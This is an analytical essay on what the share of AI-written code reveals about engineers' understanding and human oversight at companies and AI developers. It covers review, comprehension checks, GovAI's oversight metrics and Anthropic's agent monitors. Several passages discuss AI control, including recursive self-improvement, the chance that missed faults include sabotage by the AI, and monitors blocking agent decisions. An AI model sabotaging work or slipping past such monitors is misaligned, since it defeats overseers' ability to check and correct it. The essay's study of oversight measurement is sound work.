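If people approve AI-written code without understanding it, more faults should get through. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for such faults in commits by five AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Cursor, from more than 6,000 public repositories. They identified the commits by marks the tools had left. They then ran static analysis tools, which inspect code for problems without running it, on the files as they were immediately before and after each commit.

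Suppose a file has three problems before an AI commit and four after it. If two of the original problems are gone, the AI has fixed two and introduced three. Checking only the finished file would attribute all four to the AI. Liu and colleagues sort the problems into security weaknesses, likely errors and "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as a function that does six unrelated jobs.

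Static analysis can detect that a program never uses a result it has calculated, but not that the company wanted the first instalment to be larger than the others. A reviewer who understands the purpose of the code can catch that, so the faults that best reveal a lack of understanding are often the ones these tools miss. Conversely, a reviewer who understands the code perfectly may accept a "smell" because the page will be deleted next month.

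Mao and colleagues took the small differences they found between labelled AI code and older human code as a sign that developers use AI carefully on real work. The labels may explain part of this, since people who write a comment saying that ChatGPT produced a function are probably more careful than average. Some functions were also sorted wrongly. Of 100 that they checked by hand, 87 had really been labelled as AI-generated, and the mistakes would make the two groups look slightly more alike than they are. Tools that leave no mark have the same effect in studies of commits. At Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, one of the heaviest users of Claude Code had the AI label switched off, so a researcher would have counted all of that person's code as human.

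Changes made to code after it is merged may be more informative. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Rahman and Shihab found that people modify agents' code less often than human code, but that when they do, they are more often correcting a mistake than adapting the code to a new need. The lower rate could mean that the code is good, or that engineers avoid changing code they don't understand and build new features around it, which is how, in Naur's account, a dead program loses its structure.

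Entelligence's *Token Maxxing Is Making Engineering Teams Slower* (2026) counted reverts, which undo merged changes. Across 2,444 organisations, reverts grew 3.7-fold while pull requests grew 2.6-fold. If both figures are simple counts, the average change became about 40% more likely to be undone. Entelligence sells software for managing engineering work, so it too benefits from reports of engineering problems. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverts as a main measure, because teams also undo changes when they redesign something. A quick revert can even be a good sign, since somebody noticed the problem and knew which change had caused it.

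Despite these signs of trouble, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, according to Woodruff. With 44% more code, that would mean fewer reported bugs per line. But customers and testers can report only the faults they run into, and much of the extra code did not become finished work.

### Cases of lost understanding

Pessimists worry that AI-written code will break and nobody on the team will understand it well enough to repair it. There is little public evidence of this happening at a company.

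The closest case in Chen and Stratton's research comes from the junior engineer who described the senior-approval rule, which the company introduced after AI-generated commits had caused outages. This is one person's account among 21 interviews, and the company is anonymous. It shows that managers there blamed AI-written code and wanted more experienced people to look at it, but not that repairs took longer than usual. It also doesn't show that the engineers couldn't understand the code, since people cause outages with code they understand too.

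Storey described a student team that could no longer make simple changes to its own product. That team is a better match, but it had no paying customers or senior colleagues.

Companies have little reason to publish cases in which an outage lasted longer because nobody understood the code. An outage report normally explains what went wrong and how the engineers fixed it. If the repair took three days instead of three hours for this reason, an outsider would see only a difficult fault. Such cases may also be rare, because a team that doesn't understand its code can ask an agent to find the fault, and the agent often succeeds. The team then restores the service but still doesn't understand the code, and the outage record wouldn't show that.

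A convincing case would need the history of the faulty code, the time from the first alarm to the repair, and the number of failed fixes, and the same details for faults in code that people wrote. Some companies keep all of this internally. Chen and Stratton have data on 445 million events, including bug reports but no outages, so they can't compare how long the two kinds of code take to repair.

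## The share as a measure at AI developers

At a company that builds AI, the codebase includes the software that trains, tests and monitors its next models. People therefore also read the AI-written share at Anthropic or OpenAI as a sign of how automated AI development has become and whether humans can still oversee it. The possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor, motivates both readings. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached this point, but that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

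### From more code to faster progress

If people write as much code as before and AI adds the rest, an AI-written share of 90% means ten times as much code. But Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that such a share would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive, mainly because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, and AI now adds 900 lines that are each worth a tenth as much to the company. AI's share is 90%, but her total output is worth only 1.9 times as much as before.

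A commenter on the article objected that this could be true only if the quality of Anthropic's merged code had dropped a lot, and expected at least a fourfold gain. But good code can still add little value. Anthropic's staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and do long-postponed cleanup that nobody would otherwise have done. A well-written tool that saves one colleague ten minutes can pass review as easily as a feature that thousands of customers pay for.

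Engineers also do much besides coding. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer implies if that other work is a strict bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work, such as deciding what to build, and each line of code still requires as much of it, they could at most double their output, even if coding took no time. They could merge eight times as much code only if other work used to take no more than an eighth of their time. If it took more, then either the new code needs less thought per line, which suggests it is worth less, or AI has sped up the other work too. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

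The gains reported at Anthropic get smaller as the measure moves from code towards progress. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024, and research staff put their own output at about four times what it would have been without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on a small team's 11-week study of the company, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found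 most informative.

The staff estimate is also weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of its staff and concluded that one could learn little from it about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

Even a reliable figure for staff productivity would not show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) puts the threshold far lower, at staff working about five times as fast. METR's later estimate of a doubled pace fits Redwood's figure more easily, although by then the staff had stronger models than in the spring.

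Redwood Research still thinks the AI-written share of merged lines has some predictive value and may be worth tracking, because it is easier to measure than the total speed-up. Anthropic's history supports this, since its AI-written share and its code per engineer both began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself.

The signal weakens as the share approaches 100%. Suppose an engineer writes 160 lines a day and AI writes the rest:

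| Lines merged per day | Written by the engineer | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 160 | 80% |
| 1,600 | 160 | 90% |
| 3,200 | 160 | 95% |

The last doubling adds 1,600 lines a day for somebody to understand but raises the share by only five points. At a company where AI already writes most of the code, the share can therefore stay almost flat while the amount of code AI writes grows quickly.

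### Reviewing at Anthropic

Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it once AI writes code as well as they do. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a change takes six hours to write and two to review, an engineer whose agent does all the writing can finish four times as many changes. To go faster still, she has to shorten the review, which may be the only time she studies the code.

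An automated Claude reviewer now reads every change to Anthropic's codebase before it is merged. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Those bugs had got past skilled engineers, so the reviewer adds real protection, though Anthropic doesn't give the number of false alarms. According to Anthropic, engineers had written the faulty code, so the result may not carry over to code written by Claude, where the reviewer could share the author's wrong assumptions.

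An AI reviewer can also make a product more reliable without helping anyone understand it. If engineers read less code because they trust the reviewer, incidents may become rarer while comprehension debt grows.

Anthropic has stronger evidence that Claude's code works than that other engineers can understand it. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if Claude clearly did the job without needing corrections. Over the past year, staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often. Anthropic takes that as a sign of better code, and it probably is, but people also make fewer corrections when they no longer follow the details.

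Anthropic offers only staff opinion, which is divided, on whether other engineers can understand the code. Clear code takes less effort to understand, but someone still has to study it. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic explains that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. Reading 800 fixes at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the fixes a person read.

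The employee who had "no idea what I've been up to anymore" was describing days when things break for unclear reasons. Comprehension debt should do the most harm on such days, but it doesn't necessarily make failures last longer. After one upgrade, tens of thousands of training jobs started to crash, and an engineer handed the problem to Claude with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. People's lost understanding would then matter mainly when Claude can't find the fault, or when they have reason to doubt its explanation.

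Another employee missed the small favours that colleagues used to do for one another, such as helping to get a script running. Each one, the employee wrote, created "a little mutual awareness". Such favours may be becoming rarer at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers post less in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding office hours. Agents now answer many of those questions, probably faster. But conversations with colleagues also spread knowledge of how a system works, much as newcomers in Naur's account learned from the people around them. A team can lose these conversations even if the share of its code written by AI stays the same.

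### Oversight and how to measure it

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, proposed a way to track such changes. They define oversight of AI development as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI's output for errors. On this definition, a manager who can stop every agent with one button but doesn't know what they are doing has little oversight, as does an engineer who understands the work perfectly but has no power to change it.

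Chan and colleagues focus mainly on the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation could narrow this gap, because agents leave detailed logs and give people more time to check the work. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check and people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice mistakes. At an AI developer, the problems they miss could include sabotage by the AI.

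They quote Google's figure of 50% AI-generated code once, as evidence that many people have adopted AI tools. The share of code written by AI is not among the fourteen metrics they propose. Several of those metrics concern the abilities of AI systems, computing power or spending. Four bear most directly on whether people understand the work.

#### Researchers' time

Software would record what researchers do on their screens, and AI would sort it into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI's output. A company would then publish the average and median share of time spent on each. If code per engineer rises eightfold while the hours spent reviewing stay the same, people have an eighth as much time to review each line, unless they each review code that others skip. The AI-written share alone doesn't measure this drop in review time. But recorded time doesn't measure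 mental effort, and staff may reasonably object to software that records their screens.

#### Defects sorted by level of review

For a random sample of AI's work, such as pull requests, the company would record what kind of review each piece received, how much AI helped with the review, and any defects that people found later, with their severity and the time it took to find them. This measure comes closest to testing whether review works. The company would need to know which code AI wrote, so the attribution system behind the share would be useful here even though the share itself is not on the list.

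Suppose a company finds defects in 8% of the changes that a person read closely and in 3% of those that nobody read. The difference arises because engineers closely read risky changes, such as those to the payment system, and let changes to an internal help page through. People are also more likely to notice defects in a payment system. To learn what close reading achieves, the company would have to choose some changes for it at random, whatever their risk, and compare them with similar changes handled as usual.

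#### Headcount

A count of researchers by team and seniority shows how many people are available to understand and check the work. If a team of twelve shrinks to four because agents write most of its code, each remaining person has to know three times as much of the system. Chan and colleagues warn that headcount may stay high or even grow until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable while AI still depends on them for some tasks. They also want to track how widely researchers differ in performance, and mention the number of commits as one possible measure. Commit counts would work badly where agents make the commits.

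#### Permission to act without approval

The company would list what its AI systems may do, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and how much human approval each action needs. An AI that writes all of a company's code but needs a person's approval for each change leaves people more control than one that writes half of it and merges its own work. However, the required approval may be only a formality. Chan and colleagues consider permission lists and researchers' time among the easiest oversight measures to start with, and think the sorted defects would take the most work.

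### Four figures to publish beside the share

A company that wants to draw conclusions about human understanding from its AI-written share would get most of the information it needs from four of the fourteen metrics.

The easiest improvement is for a company to define the share it publishes, giving the unit, the scope and the attribution rule. Anthropic's footnote shows that two sentences can make a percentage much easier to interpret. A definition may make the headline less flattering. A company could still disguise a change of method as growth, so whenever it changes the definition, it should publish the share under both the old and new definitions for at least one period.

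Lines merged per engineer measure how much new code there is to understand, and version control already contains the data. The average can hide large differences between engineers. In mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation made use of agents that was worth more than $600 a day at the prices customers pay, while use at the 90th percentile was worth more than $7,000. If output is similarly uneven, most of the unread code may come from a few people, so the company should publish the 90th percentile as well as the median. It should also leave out build tools' output, which nobody needs to read.

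The third figure is the fraction of AI-written lines that a person has read. It separates companies that study their agents' code from those that only approve it. It is harder to collect, because approval records don't show what the approver looked at. The company could log which files people open during review, or ask a random sample of engineers soon after each merge which parts they read. Logging has the same privacy problem as time tracking, and engineers who know that managers want a high number will open every file and scroll to the end. The figure should also count the submitter and the reviewer separately, since two people might understand a change that both have read.

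The most informative figure would be the score on a comprehension check. Every quarter, the company would draw a random sample of changes merged about a month earlier and question the people responsible for each one, who would answer without help from AI. The questions could cover the four abilities that make up understanding by asking what the program will do with a given input, where they would add a given feature, why the code retries twice, and what else would have to change if it retried three times. A colleague would grade the answers. Bodkin and colleagues, who counted agents' marks in public repositories, propose comprehension audits as a way to reduce the risks of automated AI research.

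A company can estimate the percentage of its changes that somebody can explain, to within about ten points either way, by checking a sample of roughly 100, however many thousands it has merged. (The usual formula for 95% confidence is *n* = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1², or 96.) If each check takes half an hour for the engineer and half an hour for the marker, a quarterly sample takes 100 hours. Halving the margin of error would quadruple the time.

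In a laboratory, people who know that a test is coming may study harder and so distort the result. At a company, the extra study would be welcome, as long as nobody knows in advance which changes the sample will include. As Wheeler's criticism makes clear, an engineer might still explain every sampled change well without knowing how the changes interact. A company could also make the check easier to pass by asking easy questions, so an outside evaluator should write at least some of them.

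The table shows three invented companies with the same AI-written share. For simplicity, it assumes that every change is the same size.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written share | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Lines merged per engineer per day | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Lines that a person read | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Sampled changes that somebody could explain | 85% | 50% | 35% |
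| Lines per engineer per day that nobody could explain | 30 | 400 | 520 |

Companies A and B are identical in the first row but differ in the second. In the third row, B looks as careful as A and much more careful than C, but B's engineers skimmed the code, and the check puts them closer to C. A reader would probably trust B too much without the check, and could not see without the number of lines that B adds more than thirteen times as much unexplained code as A.

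### What AI developers published in autumn 2026

AI developers published many more numbers about their own work in the second half of 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. It also published data on experiments per researcher and on how often agents succeed. The company treats the amount of code its researchers produce as easy to measure but hard to interpret, and gives no percentage of code written by AI. Instead, it sorts agents' work by type, using a list of more than 60 research tasks that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had announced in June. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

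OpenAI reports that, over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure bears indirectly on understanding, because a person has to follow at least part of what an agent is doing to steer it usefully. But a researcher can also steer by writing "that's still failing, try again", and OpenAI reports neither the fraction of code that people read nor any test of what they understand.

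Anthropic followed on 17 September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. Claude was "leading" 26% of the work in August, up from practically none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Leading means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The share of work Claude leads is a better measure of automation than the share of code AI writes, because it covers more than coding and takes account of who directs the work.

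Anthropic's agents make too many decisions for people to read them all. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, by the Chinese journalist 杨, reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and that its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. A person who spent one second on each of a billion decisions would need about 140 years of full-time work. The block rate counts only what the monitors stopped, so it is not an error rate. It is also evidence about control but hardly any about understanding, because a monitor can stop an agent from deleting a database even if nobody knows how the agent's last thousand merged changes work.

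The most recent disclosure was Anthropic's pretraining loss over time. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published it on 4 December, a month after OpenAI published its own. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before the later stages of its training. Companies could use it to agree on limits that they would not cross until they understood their models' behaviour better, but it gives no information about how well engineers understand their code.

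Of the four companion figures, Anthropic has published a definition and a rough version of lines per engineer, as a multiple of earlier years. OpenAI's September report has no figure for how much code people read or for a comprehension check, and neither ABC News nor 杨 mentions either figure from Anthropic. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding these two figures than details of training methods. A rival would learn little from the fact that people had read 60% of a company's code, but customers and regulators might learn a good deal.

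A company that doesn't want to publish the figures could let outsiders check them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could draw the sample of merged changes and ask the questions themselves. Chan and colleagues recommend outside checks partly because a company that fears regulation might understate how much it has automated. A company raising money might overstate it, and both would have reason to overstate how well their people understand the code.
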